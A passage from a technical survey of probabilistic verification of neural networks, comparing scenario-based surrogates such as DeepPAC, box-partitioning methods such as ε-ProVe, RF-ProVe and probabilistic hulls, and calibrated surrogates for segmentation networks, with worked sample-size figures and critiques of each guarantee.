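This chance is an average over all the samples one might have drawn. For a guarantee with an error chance, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed that the probability of breaking the limit exceeds η with a chance of at most

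Σ C(K, i) ηⁱ (1 − η)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of K. With one unknown, the sum is just (1 − η)^K, and setting it equal to δ gives the plain sampling bound. Every additional weight in the surrogate raises the number of samples needed.

Li and colleagues use a simpler condition, which they take from Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*:

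K ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/δ) + d).

A surrogate for one wrong label has m + 1 weights, and λ is one more unknown. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the condition gives these sample sizes:

| Image | Wrong labels fitted together | Unknowns | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 1 | 786 | 159,000 |
| 28×28, grey | 9 | 7,066 | 1.4 million |
| 224×224, colour | 1 | 150,530 | 30 million |
| 224×224, colour | 999 | 150 million | 30 billion |

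The simple condition requires more samples than necessary. *Distributed Algorithms for Robust Convex Optimization via the Scenario Approach* (2016) replaces the constant 2 with about 1.58, which reduces the first figure to about 125,000. Using the exact sum reduces it to about 87,500. The number of samples still grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The solver can also run out of memory. For MNIST with all nine wrong labels, Li and colleagues tried η = 0.4, which allows the surrogate to be wrong by more than λ on 40% of inputs. Even this weak guarantee required more than 630,000 constraints, which exceeded the solver's 10 gigabytes of memory.

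### Fewer weights and grouped pixels

DeepPAC therefore fits each wrong label in a separate linear program. It then fixes all the weights, draws a new sample and recomputes a common λ from it. Because λ is now the only unknown, the condition requires just 1,582 draws, however many pixels the image has. The exact sum requires 688. If the surrogate fits badly, λ is still valid but large. The millions of samples in the table are needed only to fit the weights and λ together, which a valid guarantee doesn't require.

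Fitting the weights well still takes many sampled inputs, and Li and colleagues reduce this number in two ways. In "focused learning", DeepPAC first fits all the weights roughly on one set of inputs, using ordinary least squares if the image is large. It then keeps these values for most pixels and refits only the largest weights on a second set. With 8,000 inputs in the second set, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, it can refit 32 weights.

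For photographs from ImageNet, DeepPAC also groups pixels. It first divides the image into a 32 × 32 grid of squares, each 7 × 7 pixels, and all the pixels in a square share one weight per colour. It fits these weights, splits each square in the quarter with the largest weights into four parts, and fits again. It uses 20,000 samples in each of six rounds and a final 1,600, for a total of 121,600, which is about 1/250 of the 30 million in the table.

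A coarser surrogate can give either more or less cautious answers. Suppose that in a 7 × 7 square, 25 pixels have a true weight of 1 and 24 have a weight of −1. Changing every pixel in the worst direction raises the score difference by 49r. The best shared weight is about 0.02, so the surrogate's maximum rises by only r. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the true score difference by about 4r, so λ makes up for only part of the missing 48r. The splitting rule would probably not split this square, because its shared weight is small.

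Reducing the number of weights brings DeepPAC's surrogate closer to a constant, which it becomes when all the weights are zero. Li and colleagues point out that existing statistical methods such as PROVERO amount to fitting a constant model, which they consider too weak to describe a network.

### What a "yes" establishes

DeepPAC checks a property that Li and colleagues call PAC-model robustness. A "yes" means that the surrogate plus λ is negative everywhere in the neighbourhood and that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the network differs from the surrogate by more than λ with probability at most η. Wherever the network is within λ of the surrogate, it keeps its label, so p ≤ η with the same confidence.

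This is no stronger a guarantee about p than plain sampling gives with 688 clean draws for the same η and δ. DeepPAC also checks the surrogate at inputs that random draws almost never reach. The surrogate's maximum lies at a corner of the neighbourhood, where every pixel has changed by the full r. If all the weights are the same size, that maximum is √(3m) standard deviations above its average over random draws, or about 48 for an MNIST image and 672 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

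The surrogate is therefore extrapolating at the corner, where its accuracy matters most. The guarantee bounds how often the network differs from the surrogate by more than λ, but not where this happens or by how much. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* treats the size of the largest violation as a separate problem that needs its own bound. DeepPAC provides no such bound, so an adversarial example may exist at the corner even when DeepPAC returns "yes".

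### Radii on digits and small photographs

The experiments covered 20 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest was ResNet152, a very deep convolutional network with 58 million weights. Most of the convolutional networks had been trained on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that, like the basic iterative method, works in many small steps.

For 12 MNIST networks, Li and colleagues searched for the largest L∞ radius at which each tool would return "yes", with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. They used the incomplete verifier ERAN for a proven lower bound on the robustness radius and the PGD attack for an upper bound. DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the two. PROVERO's were mostly above 100/255, beyond the distance at which PGD had found adversarial examples.

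DeepPAC estimates the robustness radius better than PROVERO, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is more accurate. But PROVERO estimates a different quantity, which is how large random changes can be before more than about 1% of them alter the label. A correct estimate of that can be well beyond the nearest adversarial example. DeepPAC's radii also fell only "mostly" within the bounds, so none of them is a proven lower bound.

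On 100 CIFAR-10 images and three convolutional networks, ERAN had trouble proving robustness at radii of 4/255 or more. The share of images that DeepPAC found robust was between ERAN's and the attack's at all four radii, from 2/255 to 8/255.

The next test used larger networks and five CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives two radii, in brightness levels out of 255. The initial fit used 20,000 samples for the first radius and 5,000 for the second.

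| Image | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 4 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 2 | 16 / 14 | 12 / 11 | 10 / 9 |
| 3 | 11 / 10 | 6 / 5 | 9 / 8 |
| 4 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 5 |
| 5 | 16 / 13 | 17 / 15 | 12 / 10 |

The smaller sample reduced the radius by up to three levels, probably because of noise in the weights. Every spurious weight, positive or negative, raises the surrogate's maximum.

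Raising η from 0.01 to 0.1, or δ from 0.001 to 0.1, changed the radius by at most one level. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the surrogate fits well. A less reassuring explanation is that λ depends only weakly on η and δ, because the largest of 10,000 random errors is usually only a little larger than the largest of 1,000. The radius then depends mainly on the weights, and the guarantee doesn't establish whether those weights are right at the corners.

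As further support, Li and colleagues compared the radii with DeepGini, which ranks test images by how uncertain the network's prediction is. On the four MNIST networks trained for robustness, the correlation was between −0.65 and −0.74 for DeepPAC, between −0.61 and −0.68 for ERAN and between −0.39 and −0.52 for PROVERO. This is weak evidence that one tool is more accurate than another, because uncertain predictions tend to be fragile but uncertainty doesn't measure the robustness radius.

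### ImageNet and a commercial service

Li and colleagues then tested two ResNet50 networks on ImageNet photographs with a radius of 4/255. With ten classes, DeepPAC returned "yes" for 30 of 50 images on one network and 29 on the other. It took about 1,750 seconds per image. PGD found one adversarial example on each network, so around 20 images per network remained undecided.

With all 1,000 classes, a separate surrogate for each wrong label would take too long, so DeepPAC fitted only the margin. This took about 780 seconds per image, but the number of "yes" answers fell to 10 and 6 out of 50. The margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong label, so it has a kink wherever that label changes, which makes an affine fit worse. The larger choice of wrong labels may also have made the images less robust, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

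For comparison, Li and colleagues report that PROVERO needed 737,297 samples and about 2,200 seconds per image on VGG16. The networks and hardware differed, and PROVERO's sample size depends heavily on its tolerance setting. An incomplete verifier in the ERAN family took an average of 1,021 seconds to verify a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues knew of no version of ERAN that supported ImageNet models.

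They also tested an image-recognition service from the Chinese company Baidu, without access to its network, using an image of a dandelion and a radius of 5/255. After 49,600 queries, the surrogate's maximum was above zero, so DeepPAC could not return "yes". The corresponding image was a real adversarial example, which the service labelled "sky" with a score of 0.791, ahead of "dandelion" at 0.621. The definition of robustness is also difficult to apply here, because the service can return both "dandelion" and "plant", and either would be correct.

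### Where an affine model fits poorly

Networks are nearly linear over a small enough region, which is the main argument for an affine surrogate. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that, although a network behaves much like a linear classifier in most random directions, its loss after standard training is highly curved in certain adversarial directions. DeepPAC's random samples mostly show the linear behaviour, so they can miss this curvature.

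Suppose an MNIST network has only one wrong label, with a score difference of −1 + (0.02S)², where S is the sum of all 784 pixel changes and r is 0.1. The changes nearly cancel in random draws, so S is typically about 1.6 in size and rarely exceeds 8 even among 159,000 draws. The score difference therefore stays between −1 and about −0.97, the fitted surrogate is almost flat, λ is tiny, and DeepPAC returns "yes". But brightening every pixel by 0.1 makes S equal to 78.4 and the score difference about 1.46, so the network misclassifies the image. The bound on p is still correct, because such inputs are extremely rare among random draws.

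Adversarial training reduces this problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly lowers the curvature of the loss around an image. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured the gap between the loss at an altered image and a linear prediction of that loss from the original image, and found that the loss became more linear as training used more PGD steps. Most of the convolutional networks in DeepPAC's tests were adversarially trained, which made them good candidates for an affine surrogate. Nine of the 12 MNIST networks were not, and DeepPAC's radii for these were still mostly within the bounds, but there was no similar test on larger networks with standard training.

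### Later surrogates and tests

A more flexible surrogate can fit some of this curvature. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2022) replaced the affine function with a small ReLU network and checked it with an ordinary verifier. The inputs were the settings of a simulated traffic scene, such as speeds, distances and weather, and the output was the smallest distance between the car and other road users. λ was the only unknown in the scenario program, so the sample size didn't depend on the number of weights in the surrogate. This is valid only if the samples used to set λ are separate from those used to train the surrogate. Later methods for image networks use conformal prediction to set λ.

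Unusually large values of λ also led the team to discover a fault in which the car sometimes stopped in the road for no reason. When they discarded 26 such cases out of 3,000 runs in one scenario and retrained the surrogate, λ fell from 12.03 to 2.67. But discarding samples weakens the guarantee, because the bound has to allow for them as exceptions, as *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) explains. If all 3,000 runs had been used to set λ, removing the 26 largest errors would raise the bound on η from about 0.2% to 1.5%, at δ = 0.001.

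*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied the affine surrogate to models that predict where pedestrians will walk. The inputs were the past positions of a pedestrian and their neighbours, and each position could shift by up to 3 centimetres. The surrogate approximated the prediction error in metres. Across four models, the resulting upper bound exceeded the largest error in the samples by an average of 0.06 to 0.38 metres. PGD attacks on two of the models found no counterexample in any case where TrajPAC had answered "yes". This is encouraging, but each pedestrian contributes only 16 numbers to the input, so the corners of the neighbourhood are much closer to the random samples than they are for an image.

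PAC-model robustness gives the same guarantee about the real model's failure probability as ordinary statistical tests do, although it requires the surrogate to pass a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues call it "far stronger" than the property those tests establish, because an explicit surrogate supports it.

If the network's weights are available, sampling can instead improve an existing verifier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari et al., 2025) uses sampling to tighten the linear bounds that an incomplete verifier computes. Its certified radii were up to 3.31 times as large as those of earlier methods, with at least 99% confidence. The tighter bounds also gave answers on some competition problems where formal verifiers had failed.

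Tests without a surrogate have also improved. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PROVERO's series of tests with a single test that checks the evidence as samples arrive. In searches for the largest acceptable radius, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as the new test. A "yes" from the new test means that p ≤ η, without PROVERO's added tolerance, and the test may give no verdict if the evidence is insufficient. For a user who only needs to bound p under random changes, this is more direct than fitting a surrogate.

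## Dividing the input region with ε-ProVe, RF-ProVe and probabilistic hulls

A bound on p for a whole region doesn't show where the failures lie. An engineer needs to know this to retrain the network on its failures or to switch to a backup system near them. Several methods locate the failures by dividing the region into boxes, each defined by a range of values for every input. They label each box safe, failing or undecided, and add up the probability of the boxes in each group.

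### Why counting failures is hard

An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and a #P problem is to count the solutions. Counting failing inputs is #P-complete. Marzari and colleagues proved this by reusing the proof that verification is NP-hard. In that proof, each satisfying assignment of a 3-SAT formula corresponds to exactly one failing input, so a program that counted the failing inputs would also count the formula's solutions. A complete map of the failing regions is at least as hard to compute, because the count follows from it. Even a count correct to within a constant factor would distinguish a formula with no solutions from one with a single solution, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee such a count in polynomial time unless P = NP.

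Because Exact Count runs out of time even on small networks, Marzari and colleagues also proposed a randomised alternative, CountingProVe. It splits the region into two parts that should each hold about half of the failures, keeps one part at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. Scaling up that count gives an estimate for the whole region, and repeating the procedure many times gives bounds on p. For one ACAS Xu network, the method took four hours to bound p between 2.35% and 5.22% with 99% confidence.

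Random sampling does much better on this task. A million draws from the same region gave an estimate of 2.65% in half a second, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to about 0.16 percentage points at the same confidence. The hardness results don't rule this out, because they concern exact counts and relative errors. Dividing the region is therefore worth the extra computation only when someone needs to know where the failures are or needs bounds that are certain to hold.

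### ε-ProVe tests boxes by sampling

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe, which starts with the whole input region as one box.

1. Draw n inputs uniformly from the box and compute the margin at each one.
2. If every margin is positive, label the box safe. If every margin is negative, label it failing.
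3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in two and test each part in the same way.
4. Stop when every box has a label or has reached a minimum size. Boxes that are still undecided don't count as safe.

The test in step 2 relies on tolerance limits, a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The smallest of n sampled values is a limit that at least a share 1 − η of all further values will respect, with confidence 1 − (1 − η)^n. If the smallest sampled margin is positive, at least that share of the box is safe. Setting the error chance to δ gives

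n = ln δ / ln(1 − η),

which is the plain sampling bound applied to one box. For example, if 4,603 random points all pass, at least 99.9% of the box is safe with 99% confidence.

Testing many boxes raises the chance that a bad box passes by luck, so each test needs a smaller chance of error. In the experiments, η was 0.005 and the total allowed chance of error, δ, was 0.001. The team calculated that 3,250 draws per box were enough for up to 10,000 labelled boxes, and used 3,500. The calculation should also include boxes that the method tested and then split, since a bad one could have passed too. With 3,500 draws per box, the total chance of error stays below 0.001 for up to about 41,600 tests.

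Failures may still make up as much as 0.5% of a "safe" box. Marzari and colleagues used an exact counter to check all 252 safe boxes for one two-input network. Of these, 250 had no failures, and the other two had failure rates of 0.031% and 0.049%.

| Network | Inputs | Safe share found by ε-ProVe | Reference safe share | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% | 79.10% (exact) | 335 | 0.4 |
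| ACAS Xu 2,1 | 5 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampled) | 2,462 | 26.9 |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampled) | 545 | 60.6 |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 52.95% | 55.93% (sampled) | 845 | 75.5 |

These results depend heavily on where the method cuts. With the best rule, ε-ProVe chose the input and position that most cleanly separated safe samples from failing ones. When it chose the input at random, the same ACAS Xu network needed 22,853 boxes and over four minutes, and the third navigation network took more than five minutes.

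A theorem in the paper also guarantees that the boxes cover a minimum share of the safe region, but it doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu tests, where the good coverage is only a measured result. The theorem requires η to be smaller than the volume of the smallest box, and the safe region to consist of boxes at least three times as wide as the smallest box. With five inputs, the smallest box can then fill at most (1/3)^5, or 0.41%, of the region, which is less than the 0.5% used for η.

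### RF-ProVe uses many shallow trees

ε-ProVe makes every cut within a single tree, so a poor early cut affects all the boxes below it. RF-ProVe, which first appeared in November 2025, uses many trees instead. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, based it on random forests. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the third input is below 0.4, so each of its end points is a box. A random forest trains many such trees on different random samples of the data.

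RF-ProVe draws 20,000 inputs, labels them with the network and trains decision trees with a maximum depth of five. Any leaf that contains only safe inputs becomes a candidate box. A candidate may look safe only because few samples fell inside it, so RF-ProVe draws new inputs from the box and rejects it if any of them is unsafe. Testing a single box takes 1,379 draws with η = 0.005 and δ = 0.001. RF-ProVe then removes duplicate boxes and keeps adding trees until the boxes cover a target share of the safe region, with coverage estimated from 10,000 random inputs.

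The main tests used small controllers, each with fewer than 15 inputs, for avoiding aircraft collisions, balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and joining another aircraft in formation. PREMAP, one of the comparison methods, proves that its boxes contain no failures.

| Task | Target coverage | PREMAP: boxes, coverage, seconds | ε-ProVe: boxes, coverage, seconds | RF-ProVe: boxes, coverage, seconds |
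|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 90% | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 | 122, 90.5%, 0.65 | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 |
| Pole balancing | 75% | 66, 75.5%, 32 | 72, 76.5%, 2 | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 |
| Spacecraft landing | 75% | 97, 75.1%, 85 | 440, 76.5%, 12 | 42, 75.6%, 59 |
| Formation flight | 90% | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 | 136, 90.1%, 66 |

RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target on formation flight, where ε-ProVe had memory problems. At most 0.3% of the area covered by RF-ProVe's boxes was failing. Without the filter's new draws, that figure rose to 3.4% on formation flight, so the filter is needed to keep the failing area small.

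Two steps in the guarantee are weaker than Marzari and colleagues state. First, RF-ProVe accepts a candidate box without drawing new samples if it already contains enough training samples. The tolerance formula requires samples drawn independently of the box, but the tree placed the box's edges to keep failing training samples out. Second, boxes from different trees can overlap, so the 0.5% limit on each box's failure rate doesn't apply to the boxes combined. For example, if two boxes of equal size share 90% of their volume, and each has a 0.5% failure rate with all its failures in the part it doesn't share, their combined failure rate is about 0.9%.

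Further tests used synthetic data with up to 30 inputs. Coverage stayed above 75%, and the failing share stayed below the 5% allowed. Marzari and colleagues left out image datasets because a region of pixel values has no clear meaning for a safety engineer, and because the rival methods already struggled with formation flight. The first reason is sensible if the aim is a map that people can read, but the omission leaves no evidence of how RF-ProVe would perform on images.

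Dividing the input region with occasional errors can still be useful if an exact verifier checks the final network. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, used randomised trees to find regions where a network wrongly labelled a control system's state as safe. They checked each sampled state exactly before training on it, so a badly placed region only wasted samples. An exact verifier then certified the trained network. Compared with training on failures found by gradient attacks, their method shortened certification on every benchmark and generally produced larger certified regions.

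### Probabilistic hulls replace the sampled test with a proof

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (April 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues also use samples to decide where to cut the input region, but they prove each box's label. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution. A probabilistic hull is a box aligned with that distribution, which makes its probability easy to compute. When the inputs vary independently, the box's probability is the product of the probabilities of each input's range.

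1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Sample inputs from it, some from the normal distribution and some uniformly. If both safe and failing inputs appear, keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary between the two.
3. Fit a regression tree, which places its cuts where the network's output changes most, and use its end points as new boxes.
4. Run CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier, on each new box. Label the box safe or failing if CROWN proves it, and otherwise leave it undecided.

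These steps repeat until the undecided boxes hold little enough probability. At any point,

total probability of failing boxes ≤ p ≤ 1 − total probability of safe boxes.

For example, if the safe boxes hold 92% of the probability and the failing boxes hold 3%, p is between 3% and 8%. This interval has no error chance δ because the samples affect only where the cuts go, so bad samples can only widen it.

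On nine ACAS Xu networks with five inputs, the intervals were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. ProbStar, an earlier method for ReLU networks, took longer on every network and gave wider intervals. The results were much weaker for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. In the parallel runs, its four intervals took 13 to 34 seconds and were 8, 23, 27 and 65 points wide, and the widest barely constrains p. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

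### Probabilistic branch and bound

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025, first posted in 2024) compute the same kind of interval without sampling. They also take the most probable undecided boxes and run CROWN on them. To choose a cut, they use interval arithmetic to estimate which input to divide to tighten the bounds most. They prove that the bounds on p converge to the true value if the method also regularly cuts the widest input and if inputs exactly on the boundary have zero probability.

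Boetius and colleagues compared their bounds with the results of ε-ProVe and an exact counter on ACAS Xu. The last column below adds the estimates that Marzari and colleagues reported for the same networks and property, each from a million draws.

| Network | Exact p (time) | Certain bounds, 10 seconds | Certain bounds, 1 hour | ε-ProVe upper bound (time) | Million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
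| 4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 3.61% (65 s) | 1.44% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.73% (20 s) | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 4.52% (57 s) | 2.26% |

For the first and last networks, branch and bound gave a tighter upper bound in ten seconds than ε-ProVe did in about a minute, and its bound is certain. The comparison slightly favours ε-ProVe, because its figures are calculated as if each accepted box were completely safe. If up to 0.5% of each accepted box can fail, as in the original tests, ε-ProVe's bound for network 4,9 rises from 0.73% to about 1.2%.

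Li and colleagues report that branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine of their ACAS Xu networks. But they used a basic version that always cuts the widest input, and they counted a run as finished only when no undecided box held more than a set probability. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues has better cutting rules and gives valid bounds whenever the user stops it, so the timeouts aren't evidence that hulls are better than that algorithm.

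The number of inputs also limited branch and bound on a fairness benchmark based on US census data. It solved versions with one to seven inputs in under 30 minutes each, but the one with eight took more than an hour. With four inputs, enlarging the network to as many as 10,000 neurons barely changed the time. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no more accurate and may not have had more complicated boundaries.

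### Two tests with images

None of the tests of ε-ProVe, RF-ProVe, probabilistic hulls or this branch-and-bound algorithm used a convolutional network or images. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested one convolutional network, but its toolbox samples the whole region without dividing it. The toolbox calculates the number of samples needed in one of two ways. The first estimates the probability to within a chosen error and needs the same number of samples as Hoeffding's inequality for values between 0 and 1. The second uses DeepPAC's scenario condition with a single unknown and a smaller constant, 1.58.

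The test added strong random noise to every pixel of one MNIST image of a 7 and required the network to label it correctly at least 99% of the time. With δ = 0.001, the first method needed 38,005 draws for an error of 0.01, and the second needed 1,251. According to the toolbox, the network did not meet the requirement.

That conclusion doesn't show that p was above 1%, because the second method requires every draw to pass. A network with a true failure probability of 0.1% would have at least one failure in about 71% of such samples. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues do not report how many noisy copies the network misclassified.

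Their other image test used a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures, which they describe only as feedforward. They required the aircraft to be within one metre of the runway's centreline after 100 metres, with 90% probability. The network failed this test too, and SAVER calculated that the limit would have to be 0.9 or 1.25 metres wider for it to pass, depending on the method.

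### From five inputs to 784

Cutting each input's range once produces 2^5 = 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2^784, or about 10^236, for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. No computer could store or test that many boxes.

Adaptive methods don't cut every input, so they can avoid this number when the boundary between safe and failing inputs depends on only a few of them. If the label depends on five pixels, a good rule cuts only those five. The ε-ProVe experiments allowed at most 18 splits. The synthetic tests of RF-ProVe with 30 inputs may have been easy because the safe region depended on only a few inputs, but Marzari and colleagues don't report how many it depended on.

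An image classifier's label usually depends on many pixels at once. Suppose a network fails whenever the changes to all 784 pixels add up to more than some limit, and each pixel can change by up to r in either direction. The sum then ranges from −784r to 784r. Halving one pixel's range shortens this interval by r, so halving the ranges of 18 pixels creates 262,144 boxes but shortens the interval for each box by only about 1%. Unless the limit is almost at one end of the original interval, every box still contains both safe and failing inputs, so a verifier can't prove any of them safe.

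ε-ProVe might stop much sooner on the same network. Under uniform random changes, the sum is typically about 16r in size. If the limit is 100r, practically every draw passes, and the method labels the whole region safe after testing one box. That result is correct, since far less than 0.5% of the region fails, but it is no more than the plain sampling bound and gives no information about where the failures are.

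A more promising approach is to describe changes to an image with a few numbers, such as its brightness, contrast, angle of rotation, and horizontal and vertical shift. Combined with this transformation, the network becomes a function of five inputs, however many pixels the image has. Splitting each input's range in two gives 32 boxes, and splitting it into ten gives 100,000. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe could work on this function unchanged because they only need to run the network.

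Probabilistic hulls and branch and bound would also need valid bounds on each pixel as the five numbers vary. These are simple to find for brightness, because every pixel changes by the same amount, but harder for rotation, because each pixel takes its value from different parts of the original picture as the angle changes. Boetius and colleagues already handle correlated noise by placing a linear layer in front of the network, and the same technique could turn a few numbers into a pattern of changes across a whole image. The resulting bounds would apply only to images that the chosen transformation can produce, so they would not cover an attacker who alters pixels individually.

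## Bounding the outputs of segmentation networks with calibrated surrogates

Describing an image change with a few numbers reduces the number of input dimensions in the verification problem, but some networks also have very large outputs. A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel, for instance as road, sky or pedestrian, by computing a score for each class at each pixel. For a 720 × 960 image with 12 classes, it computes 8,294,400 scores, while a classifier with 12 classes computes 12.

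A verifier that carries sets of values through the network must bound all of these scores. In *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks*, Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) did this on M2NIST, where each image contains several handwritten digits and the network outputs 59,136 scores. They found that networks with fewer ReLU layers were easier to verify, and they saved time with a relaxed method that accepts looser bounds.

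Sampling has a different difficulty, which is that bounding each pixel separately takes too many draws. For the bounds on failure probability to add up to 0.1% over 691,200 pixels, each pixel's bound must be about 1.4 in a billion. The plain sampling bound would then need several billion clean draws for a single image. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reducing each draw to one number that covers every score.

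### One number for millions of scores

The method starts from a family of perturbed images,

x′ = x + α₁u₁ + … + α_d u_d.

Each u_i is a fixed pattern, such as the darkening of one pixel, and each coefficient α_i has a stated range. Random coefficients give random perturbed images.

The simplest version, which Hashemi and colleagues call naive, uses two separate samples of these images. From the first, it computes the average c_j of each score and the largest distance w_j that the score moved from that average. For each image in the second, the calibration sample, it then computes

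R = the largest value of |y_j − c_j| / w_j over all scores y_j.

The ℓ-th smallest of the n calibration values, R_ℓ, gives each score the range c_j ± w_j R_ℓ. Suppose a network has two scores, with averages of 2 and 5 and largest distances of 0.5 and 2. An image with scores of 2.6 and 4 has ratios of 1.2 and 0.5, so its R is the larger one, 1.2. If R_ℓ is 1.3, the ranges are 2 ± 0.65 and 5 ± 2.6. If a new image's R is at most R_ℓ, all its scores lie within their ranges, so we don't need to add up a separate failure probability for each score.

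The resulting box can be much too large. It allows every combination of scores within the ranges, including many that never occur. The score that deviates most relative to its w_j also widens the ranges of the other eight million scores.

### The surrogate and its error box

Hashemi and colleagues therefore put the box around a surrogate's errors instead of around the scores. *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the team's verification tool, NNV, describes the steps.

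1. Draw training perturbations and record their coefficients and the network's scores.
2. Find the direction in which the scores vary most, subtract each output's component along it, and repeat. After N rounds, N numbers summarise each output.
3. Train a small ReLU network to predict these N numbers from the d coefficients. Expanding its predictions back to full size gives the surrogate.
4. Compute the set of all outputs that the surrogate can produce over the whole range of coefficients. The small network makes this feasible with ordinary reachability analysis.
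5. Draw fresh calibration perturbations, subtract the surrogate's scores from the network's, and put a naive box around the differences.
6. Enlarge the surrogate's set by adding every point of the box to every point of the set.

For example, if the surrogate's score for "sky" at a pixel lies between 3 and 4 and its error lies between −0.2 and 0.3, the network's score lies between 2.8 and 4.3.

DeepPAC also uses samples to bound the error of its affine surrogates. The surrogate used here can be nonlinear, and it models all the scores together. Any approximation error, including error from the compression, makes the error box larger.

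### Coverage and confidence

The conformal rank argument gives a probability averaged over calibration samples. Hashemi and colleagues instead state the guarantee at two levels:

Pr( Pr(new R ≤ R_ℓ) > 1 − η ) > 1 − δ.

The inner probability is taken over a new perturbation of the same image, and the outer one over the calibration sample. The error probability δ equals the probability of at most n − ℓ events in n independent draws, where each draw produces an event with probability η.

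If the bound is the largest of 8,000 calibration errors, then ℓ = n, and the chance δ that more than 0.1% of new perturbations have errors above it is 0.999^8000, or about 0.0003. This is the plain sampling bound, with "exceeds the error bound" in place of "changes the label". Using the second-largest error prevents a single extreme draw from setting the size of the box, but raises δ about ninefold.

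| Calibration samples | Error used as the bound | η | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | largest | 0.1% | 0.0003 |
| 8,000 | second largest | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| 9,230 | second largest | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | second largest | 0.01% | 0.0005 |
| 200,000 | third largest | 0.01% | 0.0000005 |

None of these figures depends on the number of scores or the size of the network. Hashemi and colleagues tested the last setting on a toy network with 60 hidden layers and two outputs. On average, about 15 in a million new outputs should exceed the third-largest of 200,000 values. They measured 13 in a million outside the naive box.

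### Robust, non-robust and unknown pixels

The enlarged set gives a range for each class score at each pixel. If the lowest possible score of one class is above the highest possible score of every other class, that class has the highest score throughout the set. The method then marks the pixel robust if this class is the network's original label and non-robust if it is a different one. If no class meets this condition, the method marks the pixel unknown. The robustness value of an image is the percentage of its pixels marked robust.

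A pixel is non-robust if its label changes under every perturbation in the set, so no pixel can be proven non-robust if the set includes the original image. A pixel whose label changes under only some perturbations should come out as unknown. Many pixels whose labels never change should also come out as unknown, because the computed output set is larger than it needs to be.

A high robustness value can also leave an important object uncertified. In a 720 × 960 street scene, a value of 99% leaves 6,912 pixels uncertified, enough for a 48 × 144 block that could contain a whole pedestrian.

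As with DeepPAC, plain sampling could give the same guarantee about labels. A user could choose a group of pixels using a first sample, then check that none of them changed label in 8,000 fresh draws. But the reachable set also bounds the scores, so a user can check other properties of the output without drawing again.

### Road scenes and medical scans

The small ReLU network is hard to use when the family has many coefficients, and NNV's documentation recommends the naive method in that case. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), a follow-up by Hashemi and colleagues, replaces this network with a "clipping block". The block takes the segmentation network's own compressed output and moves it onto the convex hull of the compressed training outputs (the smallest convex set that contains them) if it lies outside. The hull is the surrogate's reachable set by construction,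 so step 4 needs no calculation. However, if the compression keeps more than a few dozen directions, a new output will usually fall outside the hull of a few thousand earlier ones, and the error box has to cover the difference.

The follow-up tested the networks below. Lung Segmentation contains chest X-rays, OCTA-500 contains scans of blood vessels in the eye, and CamVid and Cityscapes contain street scenes. The experiments in the first three rows used 8,000 calibration samples per image with η = 0.1% and the second-largest error. The Cityscapes experiment used the naive method with 921 samples and η = 1%.

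| Dataset | Image size | Network weights | Output scores | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
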